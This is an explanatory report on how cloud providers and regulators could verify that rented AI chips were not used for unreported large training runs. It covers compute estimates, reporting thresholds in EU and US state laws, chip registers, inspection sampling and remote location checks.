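# How cloud providers could prove that their chips were not used for unreported large AI training runs

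## What a cloud provider would have to prove

Cloud providers own data centres full of AI chips and rent them, by the hour or for months, to companies that build or run AI systems. Several governments now expect developers to report the largest training runs, the long computations that produce new AI models. An authority that collects these reports will want to know whether any are missing, and the provider is a natural party to ask. If a customer rented 10,000 chips for 100 days and reported nothing, the provider would know the number of chips and the dates from its billing records, but it normally would not know what code ran on them.

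*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) lists what providers can see, based partly on conversations with providers and on their privacy policies. All providers hold billing data. They also routinely measure power use and network traffic, and some record how busy each chip is. Providers are best placed to show what their chips were used for, but they typically cannot keep or inspect a customer's code, data and training settings, because they deliberately design their services that way. A regulator, auditor or foreign government that wants assurance (the *verifier* from here on) therefore needs more evidence than the provider's word and invoices.

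### Training, inference and the count of operations

The AI models at issue consist mostly of numbers called parameters or *weights*, often hundreds of billions of them. Training sets their values. The training program feeds the model a batch of text or other data, cut into short pieces called tokens, and measures the error in the model's predictions. It then calculates whether to raise or lower each weight to reduce the error, adjusts them all slightly, and takes the next batch. A large run repeats this cycle many thousands of times over weeks or months. The developer saves copies of the weights during the run, called *checkpoints*, so that a crash does not erase all the progress. Checkpoints are also useful to a verifier because each one records the state of the training at a given moment. *Inference* is the use of the finished model to compute outputs, such as answers to users' questions,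 while the weights stay fixed.

Training and inference run on the same AI chips, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, which multiply and add large arrays of numbers very fast. The weights of a large model do not fit in one chip's memory, so the developer spreads them over many chips, which exchange results at every training step. A group of chips connected to work together in this way is called a *cluster*.

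The usual measure of a training run's size is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) in it, that is, of single multiplications and additions. For language models a rule of thumb gives a good first estimate:

**training computation in FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training takes per parameter and token. To make a prediction, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 operations. Calculating the corrections takes about twice as many, which adds 4. Inference needs no corrections, so it takes only about 2 operations per parameter and token. The rule is most accurate for ordinary training on a fixed body of text. If a model activates only some of its parameters for each token, only those count. Reinforcement learning adds the computation needed to generate trial answers.

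Training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 3.8 × 10^9 × 3.3 × 10^12 ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* gives the same figure for this example, which comes from the guidelines on the EU's AI Act.

One can also estimate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the time they ran, their peak speed and their *utilisation*, the share of that peak they achieved. The European Commission (2025) lists this approach alongside an architecture-based one in those guidelines. In another example that PPC Land reports, a developer's training run took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100 chips and used 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. An H100 can do roughly 10^15 operations a second, so the chips achieved about half their peak.

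The provider knows how many chips a customer used and for how long, but relies on the customer for the model's parameter count and the number of training tokens. If the declared model would have needed only a tenth of the computation those chips could have done in that time, someone has to account for the remaining capacity.

If the 10,000 chips from the opening example are H100s running at 40 per cent utilisation, they could perform about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP in their 100 days. That is enough to train one model with 500 billion parameters on 11.5 trillion tokens, which would be well above 10^25 FLOP, one of the reporting thresholds in use. It is also enough to train about 460 models of the 3.8-billion-parameter size, each taking the cluster about five hours and falling far below any threshold. The customer could also have trained nothing and used the chips to serve a chatbot, and the invoice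 would be the same in all three cases.

### The positive claim and the negative one

The easiest claim for a developer to prove is that a particular model came from a particular training run on particular chips. The developer hands over a record of the training, and the verifier repeats parts of it on chips it trusts and checks whether the results match. But the verifier wants to know whether any other large run took place on any of the provider's chips at any time during the period.

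A provider can prove what some of its chips did and still leave most of its computing capacity unaccounted for. If a provider with 100,000 H100s proves beyond doubt what 20,000 of them did for 90 days, that run accounts for only about 5 per cent of the chip-hours available in a year. At 40 per cent utilisation, the remaining chip-hours could hold about 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP, enough for a dozen runs of 10^26 FLOP each, and the proof would give almost no evidence about whether those runs took place.

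A provider would still need positive proofs of what its declared jobs were. Without them, it could label every chip-hour in use "inference" and the totals would add up. It could also overstate how much computation a job used to hide computation that went elsewhere. To be convincing, a provider must therefore show both that the declared jobs were what it and its customers said they were, and that the remaining computation is too small to hold an undeclared run.

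### How researchers came to pose the question

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Chinchilla is a language model from 2022), Shavit (2023) made an early and unusually concrete proposal for proving that a forbidden training run did not happen, in part by proving which runs did. At random moments, each chip's firmware, its lowest layer of software, would take a snapshot of the weights in the chip's memory and store a *hash* of it, a short fingerprint that identifies the data without revealing it. The developer would keep a *training transcript*, a record from which others could repeat parts of the run. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips, read the stored hashes and ask the developer for a transcript that leads to each snapshot. Governments would track chips from the factory onwards so that nobody could build up a secret stock.

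Because every chip used in a run carries traces of it, inspectors need to find only one of those chips. Shavit assumed a world stock of ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. To have a 90 per cent chance of catching a run of about 10^25 FLOP within 30 days of its end, inspectors would have to sample roughly 232,000 chips a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would take about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency employed in 2021.

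The estimate assumes that the firmware and transcript checks work against a determined cheat, but Shavit proposed a design that still had open problems. Its guarantee is also narrower than the claim that no unreported large run took place. A snapshot from the first 10^26 FLOP of a run does not show that the run went past 10^26, so with a threshold there, the scheme would guarantee detection only for runs of at least twice that size. More seriously, the firmware could not tell training from, say, climate modelling, so some chips would need an exemption. The guarantee would then cover only the chips that their owner lets the verifier monitor, and the verifier would again have to rely on the invoice for the rest.

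Section 5.2.2 of *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) suggests that chip owners, such as cloud providers, may want to show which models customers trained on their chips, as evidence that their compute is "not being used for unreported large-scale training runs". The survey names two ways to show this.

One method uses a *trusted execution environment*, a protected area inside a processor. It could sign a statement about the exact program it ran, or return a hash of the inputs and outputs so that the owner can later prove what they were without publishing them. Reuel and colleagues noted that current chips lacked the firmware for this, that the firmware might have to be unusually secure, and that the method could slow the largest clusters too much to be practical.

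The other route needs no special chips in the provider's data centre. The developer saves hashed snapshots and a transcript of the training run, and a trusted neutral cluster checks whether the transcript produces the weights. Randomness in training makes exact repetition difficult, a cluster that both sides trust is hard to build, and checking the largest models is costly. Large jobs outside AI, such as climate simulations, need a separate kind of proof. For these, the survey offers little beyond workload classification and the hope of finding an analogue to the methods for training.

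As the survey describes them, both routes certify particular jobs. Neither compares the total computation in those jobs with what the chips could have done. Without that comparison, a provider can certify any number of legitimate jobs and still not prove that its chips weren't also used for an unreported large training run.

### Four things to verify

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) covers how states could verify any rule on large-scale AI, including reporting rules. It defines large-scale AI as work that occupies thousands of high-end chips for several months. That is near the legal thresholds, since 5,000 H100s running for 90 days at 40 per cent utilisation perform about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The paper divides the task into verifying declared and undeclared uses of computation, and divides each of those again. The right-hand column applies this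 division to a single provider and a reporting rule.

| Subgoal | What the verifier has to establish | What it means for one provider |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Declared jobs were really what the declaration says | Check training, inference and non-AI work, since a false label on any of them can cover a training run |
| 1B | Accurately declared jobs obey the rules | Compare each run's computation with the threshold and look for the matching report |
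| 2A | No large undeclared job ran on known clusters | Show that the computation left over is too small to hold a reportable run |
| 2B | No large undeclared clusters exist | Mostly beyond the provider's power to prove |

If all declared uses comply and there are no undeclared ones, then all large uses comply. In practice, the verifier can't be certain about any of the four subgoals, and Baker and colleagues point out two consequences. A provider with something to hide will pick the subgoal where detection is least likely, so the whole arrangement is about as strong as its weakest part. Small violations can also add up across subgoals. With a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, a provider might use 6 × 10^25 FLOP under false labels and leave another 6 × 10^25 undeclared, and each amount would pass its own check. To allow for this, they suggest testing each subgoal at a lower threshold, for instance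 half the size that matters overall.

1B is relatively easy under a plain reporting rule. It would be much harder if the rule concerned dangerous capabilities or forbidden training data, because the verifier would then have to test the model itself. Most of the difficulty is in 1A and 2A, which correspond to the two parts of the answer given above. The usual approach to 2A is *compute accounting*, which compares all the computation the chips did or could have done with the amount used by verified jobs.

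A provider can help with part of subgoal 2B. Baker and colleagues distinguish hidden clusters inside known data centres from hidden clusters that stand alone, and a provider can let inspectors into its known buildings to count the chips. But inspecting declared buildings cannot rule out an undeclared one, whether it belongs to the provider, an affiliate or someone else. That requires intelligence services or governments that track chips through the supply chain. Technical proposals tend to assume that this problem is handled elsewhere. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) places 2B outside its scope, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) assumes in its discussion of chip use that the vast majority of AI chips have already been located. One provider can therefore claim at most that no unreported large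 run took place on the chips at its declared sites.

### Who might be lying

How strong the proof has to be depends on whom the verifier distrusts. When a provider reports to its own government, the government mainly distrusts the customer. Heim and colleagues compare the provider to a bank under anti-money-laundering rules, which keeps records, identifies its customers and answers the regulator's questions. Billing data suit this purpose well because customers can hardly alter them, though the provider could. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes audits in which the provider itself uses allocation logs and billing records to count the computation each customer received. Relying on the provider's count seems tolerable where a court can demand its records and punish false entries. Baker and colleagues also suggest a duty to report, under which a provider may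 count as complicit if it fails to report a violation it could reasonably have noticed.

Much of this no longer applies when the provider is also an AI developer, as Google and Meta are. Such a company knows exactly what ran on its chips because its own staff wrote the code, but its records come from the party under suspicion. Heim and colleagues rightly insist that a company must not escape the rules by classifying its own training as internal use. However, their scheme is much weaker in this case because it relies on an intermediary whose interests differ from the developer's. A verifier would want evidence that the company cannot simply make up, such as repeated samples of the declared jobs, independent measurements, or records that the company had to finalize before it knew which ones would be checked. Domestic law still helps, because inspectors can enter the building and employees can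 testify.

Between rival states, the verifier has to consider that a provider's government may be helping it cheat. Shavit models such a party as a "covert adversary", one that breaks the rule only if it can still appear to comply. The provider holds its chips for years, and a capable attacker with unlimited physical access can undermine their security features, so Shavit wants inspectors to check the chips themselves for signs of tampering. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* likewise warns that the confidentiality of current chips is unlikely to hold against every state, and mentions data centres built and guarded jointly by the parties as one way around the problem.

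Recent research seeks evidence that requires no trust in the operator. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, look for the rhythm of training in a facility's electricity use, so far in simulated data. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, checks declared work against the current that a GPU draws. Cankaya and colleagues specify a device that would record hashes of all traffic in and out of a data centre, without a processor that both sides would have to trust, but have not yet built it.

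Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could evade both chip-based and external monitoring until work on these methods has advanced a good deal. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews could start sooner, but their effectiveness would depend on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. Expert estimates of what it would take to develop hardware that satisfies rival governments range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board.

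## Which training runs must be reported, and what the provider's claim should say

A provider can prove that its chips were not used for an unreported large run only if a rule defines which runs must be reported. As of October 2026, the EU requires developers to notify it of models whose training computation exceeds a threshold. Three American states also use a computation threshold, but mainly to decide which developers must publish safety documents, and none of them requires a report for each training run. All these duties fall on developers, and none of the laws requires a cloud provider to show that its chips were not used for an unreported run.

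### The duties in October 2026

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that condition, or of learning that it will. Companies plan large runs and reserve chips well in advance, so the notification can be due before training ends. The developer must also keep technical documentation that includes the training time and computation used, and the Commission can ask to see it. A verifier could compare those figures with a provider's chip-hours.

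In the Act, "provider" means the developer of a model, so a cloud company has no duty under these articles unless it develops models itself. Because the Act applies to models that companies place on the EU market, a company that trains a very large model purely for its own internal processes may have nothing to notify, even if the chips are in Europe.

California's threshold is ten times higher. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually called SB 53, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The developer must publish a transparency report only if it makes such a model available to others. The report includes details such as the release date, languages and intended uses, but need not say how much computation the training took. Developers with annual revenue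 above $500 million must also send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. These summaries might reveal a large unreleased model, but they are not a register of training runs.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the governor signed the original Act in December 2025 and the amended version in March 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) finds that the Act has the same scope as California's, apart from a few added qualifiers. New York also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement names the company, its offices, its main owners and its contacts.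 The office that administers the Act can require more information in the statement, perhaps including training computation, but the Act does not require it to ask about that.

Illinois followed in July 2026, when its governor signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. It uses the same threshold and requires a similar disclosure statement from 2027. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the main new requirement, a yearly audit of large developers by an independent third party, starting in 2028. The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, but its task is to check compliance with the section on safety frameworks and transparency reports. That section does not require the auditor to count chips or add up computation. The developer also hires the auditor, so a company that conceals the run that would bring it under the law will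 not be audited.

Before enacting the bill, the Illinois General Assembly considered a version that required the state to publish a list of the large developers that had filed statements. A provider could compare such a list with its biggest customers with almost no effort. That version also set a penalty of $1,000 for each day without a filing, or $365,000 a year. A training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours on H100s at 40 per cent utilisation, and would cost about $140 million at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour. The filing penalty alone would hardly deter a company that can afford such a run.

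In September 2026, the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Nvidia and OpenAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House (text reproduced on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi). President Trump, asked whether it was binding, said "I think it's morally binding". The companies agreed to put in place internal controls on their models, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the work. The accord sets no computation threshold and does not require them to report training runs. Microsoft and Amazon, which operate two of the largest clouds, attended but did not visibly sign.

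The federal government also has a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier AI systems, which supports an executive order of 2 June 2026. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the president on 9 September to publish the framework. Without the text, outsiders could not tell whether it covered training runs.

| Text | Threshold for total training computation | Who has the duty | What the authority or the public receives |
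|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Developer that places the model on the EU market | Notification within two weeks, and documentation on request |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Developer | Report at release, and risk summaries from large developers |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | 10^26 operations | Developer | As in California, plus a disclosure statement from large developers |
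| Illinois SB 315, from 2027 | 10^26 operations | Developer | As in New York, plus a yearly audit report from 2028 |
| White House accord | None | Companies that signed, voluntarily | No report on training runs |

From 2027, California's law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions. The department must consider whether people other than the developer can verify that a model or company falls under the law. If it takes this seriously, it will soon need the kind of evidence that cloud providers hold.

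### American plans that involved cloud providers

In October 2023, US President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies to report training runs that used more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies also had to report the location and total computing power of any cluster that could theoretically perform more than 10^20 operations a second, which takes roughly 100,000 H100s. A cloud provider with a cluster that large therefore had to report it even if the provider trained no models, but it did not have to say what its customers ran there.

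In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have filled part of this gap. It would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers and to report, within 15 days, any transaction in which a foreign customer trained, or could train, a large model usable for malicious cyber activity. The report would have included the estimated number of operations and the expected start and end dates of the run. But providers would have had to report only the transactions they knew of, and the rule would not have covered runs by American customers.

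The department had not finalized the rule when the administration changed in January 2025. Trump then rescinded Order 14110, and with it the instruction to collect training reports from cloud providers. The proposed identity checks also relied on an order from January 2021, which the rescission did not affect. Neither the state laws nor the accord restores the training reports. The Remote Access Security Act, a House bill introduced in 2025, would let the Commerce Department control foreign access to American chips over the internet much as it controls chip exports. That could bring cloud providers under licensing rules, but the bill does not require reports of training runs.

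California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have required operators of large clusters to identify customers who rented enough computation to train a model above the bill's threshold, and to assess whether those customers intended to train one. This would have given providers a reason to ask customers about their plans before a run began.

### What would refute the claim

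No law specifies the claim's wording, so the provider and the verifier have to agree on it. They can test each choice of wording by imagining that someone later finds evidence of a particular training run, and asking whether that run would make the claim false.

To identify unreported runs, the verifier needs a list of reported ones. The Commission has to publish a list of the models that it classes as posing systemic risk, but the American states have no register of runs. The provider should therefore attach its own list of the large runs it knows about, which the verifier can check against whatever filings exist. The claim should also cover all AI training, because the verifier can't infer how much computation the chips did from whether a model is general-purpose or whether its developer earned more than $500 million last year. If the law exempts a large run, the provider can list it with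 an explanation.

The choice of threshold greatly affects how hard the claim is to prove. A customer with 10,000 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation reaches 10^25 FLOP in 29 days, but needs more than nine months to reach 10^26. The claim should also cover operations at any numerical precision, as the American definitions appear to do. An H100 performs about twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so a provider that assumes 16-bit training could understate a run's operations by half.

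A calendar year seems a natural **period** for the claim to cover, and the claim should count the whole of any run that falls partly within it. Otherwise, a customer could train a model from October to March, use 6 × 10^25 FLOP in each year, and stay below 10^26 FLOP in both, even though the whole run exceeds it. To count whole runs, the provider would have to keep its records for longer than the period.

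"Our cloud" is too vague a description of the **chips covered**. Some providers use part of their stock for their own models, rent extra capacity from other companies, or house chips that belong to a customer. If one company counts only the chips it owns and another counts only those it operates, a cluster operated by the first and owned by the second will appear in neither claim. A safer claim covers every AI chip that the provider or an affiliate owned or operated during the period, and lists any exceptions.

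The hardest choice is how to treat **earlier computation on the same model**. The three state laws add the computation used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes to that of the original run. Suppose a developer used 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model elsewhere and then rents chips for another 10^25 FLOP of training. The second job takes the model past 10^26 FLOP, although the job itself is only a tenth of that size. The second provider cannot detect this from activity on its own chips. It has to learn the model's history from the customer, and a verifier would want evidence for that history.

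The rules are less clear when a company continues training someone else's model. In California and New York, a frontier developer is a person who has used, or intends to use, that much computing power to train the model. A company that adds a little training to another developer's finished model therefore seems to fall outside the definition. The Illinois General Assembly left the clause about the person's own use of computing power out of its definition, so it is less certain whether such a company is excluded there.

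A separate, fixed limit for fine-tuning would make the provider's job easier. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of SB 1047, the bill would have covered any fine-tuning of an already covered model that took at least 3 × 10^25 operations. The provider would still have had to know which model the customer started from, but not exactly how much computation had gone into it. The European Commission's guidelines instead treat a company that modifies a model as the developer of a new one if the modification takes more than a third of the original training computation, so someone has to know the original figure.

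**Reinforcement learning and synthetic data** make it harder to separate training from inference. In reinforcement learning, the model produces many trial answers, and a program scores them and adjusts the weights based on the scores. The state laws name reinforcement learning but leave unclear whether computation spent on the trial answers counts. It should count, because producing them is part of the training method and can take much of its computation. Synthetic data are training texts written by an existing model. Recital 111 of the AI Act includes the computation used to generate them in the training total, while the state definitions do not mention it.

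Generating synthetic data is inference, and the chips do the same work whether the text goes to users or into a training set. A model with 500 billion active parameters needs about 2 × 5 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 10^25 FLOP to write ten trillion tokens, which alone equals the EU threshold. If the provider's claim counts this compute, the verifier has to find out where the output of large inference jobs went. If it doesn't, the provider can truthfully deny a run that the EU would count as above the threshold.

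Finally, **several providers** may each do part of one run. If three providers supply 4 × 10^25 FLOP each, the total is 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, yet each can truthfully say that no run above 10^26 FLOP took place on its chips. The developer should be responsible for the total, because only the developer is sure to know it. Each provider should be responsible for its own share and report it to a verifier who can add up the shares. This also helps against compute structuring, the deliberate splitting of a run to keep every part below the threshold.

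The claim also needs a second, lower number, a floor above which a provider must list its share of a larger run. With a threshold of 10^25 and a floor of 10^24, a run above the threshold would have to be split among more than ten providers for every share to go unlisted. The same floor covers further training of an existing model, since the provider would have to list any work above the floor on a model whose total training compute exceeds the threshold. Without a floor, even the smallest contribution to a large run would make the claim false, and no provider could prove that it had made none.

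### A weak and a strong wording

The two claims below would sound alike in a press release, but they differ greatly in meaning. Both refer to 2027 and to an annex that lists the known large runs or models.

| | Weak claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| **Wording** | "We know of no customer that used our chips in 2027 for a single training run above 10^26 FLOP, except for the runs in the annex." | "In 2027, AI chips that we or our affiliates owned or operated did no more than 10^24 FLOP of work on any model whose training has taken more than 10^25 FLOP in total, on any chips and at any time, except for the models in the annex. These figures include fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and synthetic data." |
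| **What would refute it** | Proof that such a run took place and that the provider knew | Proof that such work took place, whether or not the provider knew |
| **What it leaves open** | Runs the provider did not notice, its own runs, and runs split between providers | Shares below the floor, and chips the provider has hidden |
| **Evidence needed** | Billing records and signed statements from the largest customers | A full count of the chips, checks on what all large jobs really did, the history of the models, and a comparison of explained with available computation |

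A provider could support the weak claim today. Even at the peak 8-bit speed of an H100, 10^26 FLOP takes about 14 million chip-hours, or 1,600 chips running for a year. The provider could use billing records to rule out every customer that rented fewer chip-hours than that, then send written questions to the few that remain. But the claim depends on those customers answering honestly and on the provider being willing to ask, since a provider that made no enquiries could also sign it truthfully.

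The strong claim requires far more accuracy, especially from a large provider. At 40 per cent utilisation, 100,000 H100s can perform about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP in a year. A run of 10^26 FLOP is 8 per cent of that, one of 10^25 is 0.8 per cent, and the floor of 10^24 is only 0.08 per cent, or about seven hours' work for the whole fleet. For a provider with 5,000 H100s, the same floor is about 1.6 per cent of the yearly total, so the task is easier. The larger provider would probably have to rely much more on checks of individual jobs, or state a higher floor that its evidence can support.

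## Counting the chips and the computation they could have done

The strong claim needs a complete count, because nobody will ask about work done on chips that the provider leaves off its list. The count also has to track chips over time. If a provider lists its chips on the first day of a quarter and installs another 20,000 H100s halfway through, the list will omit 21.6 million available chip-hours. At 40 per cent utilisation, the added chips could perform about 3 × 10^25 FLOP in that time, three times the EU's threshold.

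Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking AI chips more than the buildings that house them. The world has tens of thousands of data centres, probably only a small fraction of which contain AI chips, and developers are learning to train one model across several sites. The most advanced AI chips come from fewer than 20 factories, so a verifier could track new ones from when they are made.

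### Registers, sales records and scrapped chips

The count begins with a register of the provider's chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes one in detail as part of a draft treaty. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, which goes far beyond a reporting rule, but a reporting rule could use much the same register. For every cluster larger than 16 H100s, the register would list the location, the type and number of chips, their serial numbers where available, and how they are connected. Governments would update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before anyone moves a chip.

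A register alone is only the provider's claim about which chips it has, but the verifier can compare it with the sales records of chip makers and of server makers such as Dell and Supermicro. This catches a provider that bought chips openly and then left some off the list, unless the seller falsified its records too. It doesn't catch chips that came through smugglers or informal resale. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

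Sales records are also less useful when the provider designs its own chips, as Google does, because there is no independent seller. The verifier would have to trace the chips from the factories instead. Shavit proposed a chain of custody in which each company that handles an unfinished chip is responsible for it until the next company receives it. In the last step, the chip's number and final owner are entered in a shared directory.

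*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research organisation Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Chinese owners hold about 1.1 million of the rest, and a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners holds 3.4 million. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further tracing would still leave around a million chips unaccounted for. A regulator that can demand sales records should be able to trace more chips than outside researchers can, but it also needs to know each chip's serial number and which building it is in.

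In 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that a working register would take less than a year to set up. Koopmanschap and Barten also consider it feasible to track newly made chips, because one company, TSMC, makes almost all of the advanced processors and only three companies make the fast memory those processors need. They are much less optimistic about finding existing undeclared chips. Their assessment covers only technical feasibility, not legal or commercial obstacles such as a chip maker's reluctance to hand over its customer list.

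A provider could also report working chips as scrap. If it wrote off 5,000 H100s, they could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in 58 days. The draft treaty therefore counts broken and surplus chips as working ones until an official certifies their destruction, and forbids owners to salvage parts without permission. A certificate is good evidence if the inspector read the serial number and watched the chip being destroyed. Inspectors can't do this for chips that are lost or damaged beyond recognition, and Shavit suggests an investigation whenever one owner reports many of them. Scher and colleagues leave the approved methods of destruction to an annex that is still unwritten.

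### Inspecting a sample

An inspector can check a register of 100,000 chips by examining a random sample. Suppose that 3,200 chips have been secretly removed from the building, about the number that could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. Each serial number the inspector picks at random then has a 3.2 per cent chance of belonging to a missing chip. The chance that all the chips are present after *n* picks is 0.968^*n*, which falls below 5 per cent at 93 picks. For a run of 10^26 FLOP in the same time, about 32,000 chips would have to be missing, and eight picks would be enough. In a fleet of a million, however, detecting 3,200 missing chips with the same confidence would take about 935 picks.

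This method finds registered chips that are missing from the building. To find unregistered chips in the building, the inspector has to choose racks at random, read the serial numbers and look them up in the register. Both checks are necessary, because a provider that wants spare capacity is more likely to leave chips off the register than to list chips it doesn't have.

In Shavit's proposal, the inspector compares each chip's serial number, which manufacturers often burn into the chip, with the one on the register, and looks for signs of tampering. A provider that doesn't want inspectors inside its facilities can remove the storage drives and send the servers to a neutral site. Serial numbers also prevent a provider from showing the same chips at two sites, as long as nobody can alter the numbers.

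In Shavit's scheme, inspectors would need to sample about 60 chips a year from a fleet of 100,000 to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting a training run of 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, and 771 for a run of 10^25 FLOP. But these figures assume that the chips store fingerprints of the weights they held. With the chips that providers own today, inspectors can confirm where a chip is and that it is genuine, but not what it has computed.

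An inspection also covers only the day it takes place. If chips might be moved between visits, Scher and Thiergart would add cameras inside the building and joint monitoring of its entrances. They estimate that counting chips and checking their identity could start in less than a year, and that monitoring the entrances would take less than two years to set up. Neither needs new technology, but the provider has to let inspectors in, and between rival states that access could be harder to arrange than the technical work.

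A search for undeclared buildings could start with satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that, if nobody has tried to hide them, these images reliably reveal facilities of about 10,000 H100s, which draw about 10 megawatts (MW) and need conspicuous cooling equipment. One image classifier they cite detected every data centre above 10 MW in its sample but none of the four smaller ones. A hidden cluster of 3,200 H100s would draw only about 3 MW, yet could do enough computation to pass the EU's threshold within three months.

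### Checking location from a distance

Between inspections, the verifier could use signal delay to check that the chips are roughly where they should be. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. A server at a known location sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs its reply with a secret key that no other chip has, and the server measures how long the reply takes. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Measurements from several servers narrow down the area.

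Internet traffic takes detours and waits in queues, so the chip is usually much closer than this limit. To get a tighter estimate, the verifier must assume a normal network speed, and an unusually fast connection can make a chip seem closer than it is. A slow reply is less of a problem, because the verifier can treat an uncertain location as unacceptable.

The method can show that a chip hasn't been moved to another continent, but it can't distinguish the declared data centre from a warehouse in the same city. It also provides no information about chips that aren't on the register. Anyone who copied a chip's secret key could make a different chip reply in its place. The unsolved problems that O'Gara and colleagues list include checking chips that data centres keep off the internet for security and running the checks on millions of chips.

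Scher and Thiergart estimated that location checks of this kind were two to four years away. H100s already contain a suitable key, but it is unclear how well the key would withstand a state's attempts to extract it. A separate secure processor, sealed in a tamper-proof box with the existing chip, might take one or two years to develop and another year to produce and install. A year after that estimate, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on security mechanisms in the chips themselves and still expected these to take two to five years. If a provider already admits inspectors, location checks would mainly make their visits less frequent.

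### From chips to computation

With the number of chips and the dates, the verifier can estimate how much computation they could have done:

**capacity in FLOP = available chip-hours × 3,600 × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation**

The factor of 3,600 converts hours into seconds. One example is a provider with 100,000 chips, each with a peak of about 10^15 FLOP/s, over a 90-day quarter. The table compares it with a provider ten times as large, again at 40 per cent utilisation.

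| | Example provider: 100,000 chips | Larger provider: 1,000,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Available chip-hours in 90 days | 216 million | 2.16 billion |
| Capacity | 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP | 3.1 × 10^27 FLOP |
| Share needed for a run of 10^26 FLOP (69 million chip-hours) | 32% | 3.2% |
| Share needed for a run of 10^25 FLOP (6.9 million chip-hours) | 3.2% | 0.32% |

A third of the example provider's computation for the quarter would be hard to overlook, but 3 per cent of the larger provider's could easily fall within the error of the estimate. Providers of both sizes are realistic. In 2025, Scher and colleagues classed sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents among the very largest AI data centres, while O'Gara and colleagues noted that companies were already building sites for several hundred thousand chips. The example provider therefore has about as many chips as one very large data centre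 of that year. The larger provider has about 5 per cent of the 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's count.

#### The peak rate

A manufacturer's data sheet lists several peak rates for a chip. For the H100, Scher and colleagues use 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, and Shavit rounds this to 10^15. Over the example provider's quarter, the rounding adds about 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP, more than three times the floor of 10^24 in the strong claim. Manufacturers also often advertise a figure twice as high, which applies only when many of the numbers in a calculation are zeros in a regular pattern. Large training runs rarely use this feature, and the draft treaty's definition excludes it.

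The rate depends on the number format because shorter numbers need less circuitry and less data movement. An H100 is about twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, and some newer chips gain still more from even shorter formats. The verifier doesn't know in advance which format a hidden run would use. The draft treaty deals with this by defining FLOP as the actual number of operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so developers can't reduce their total by switching to shorter numbers.

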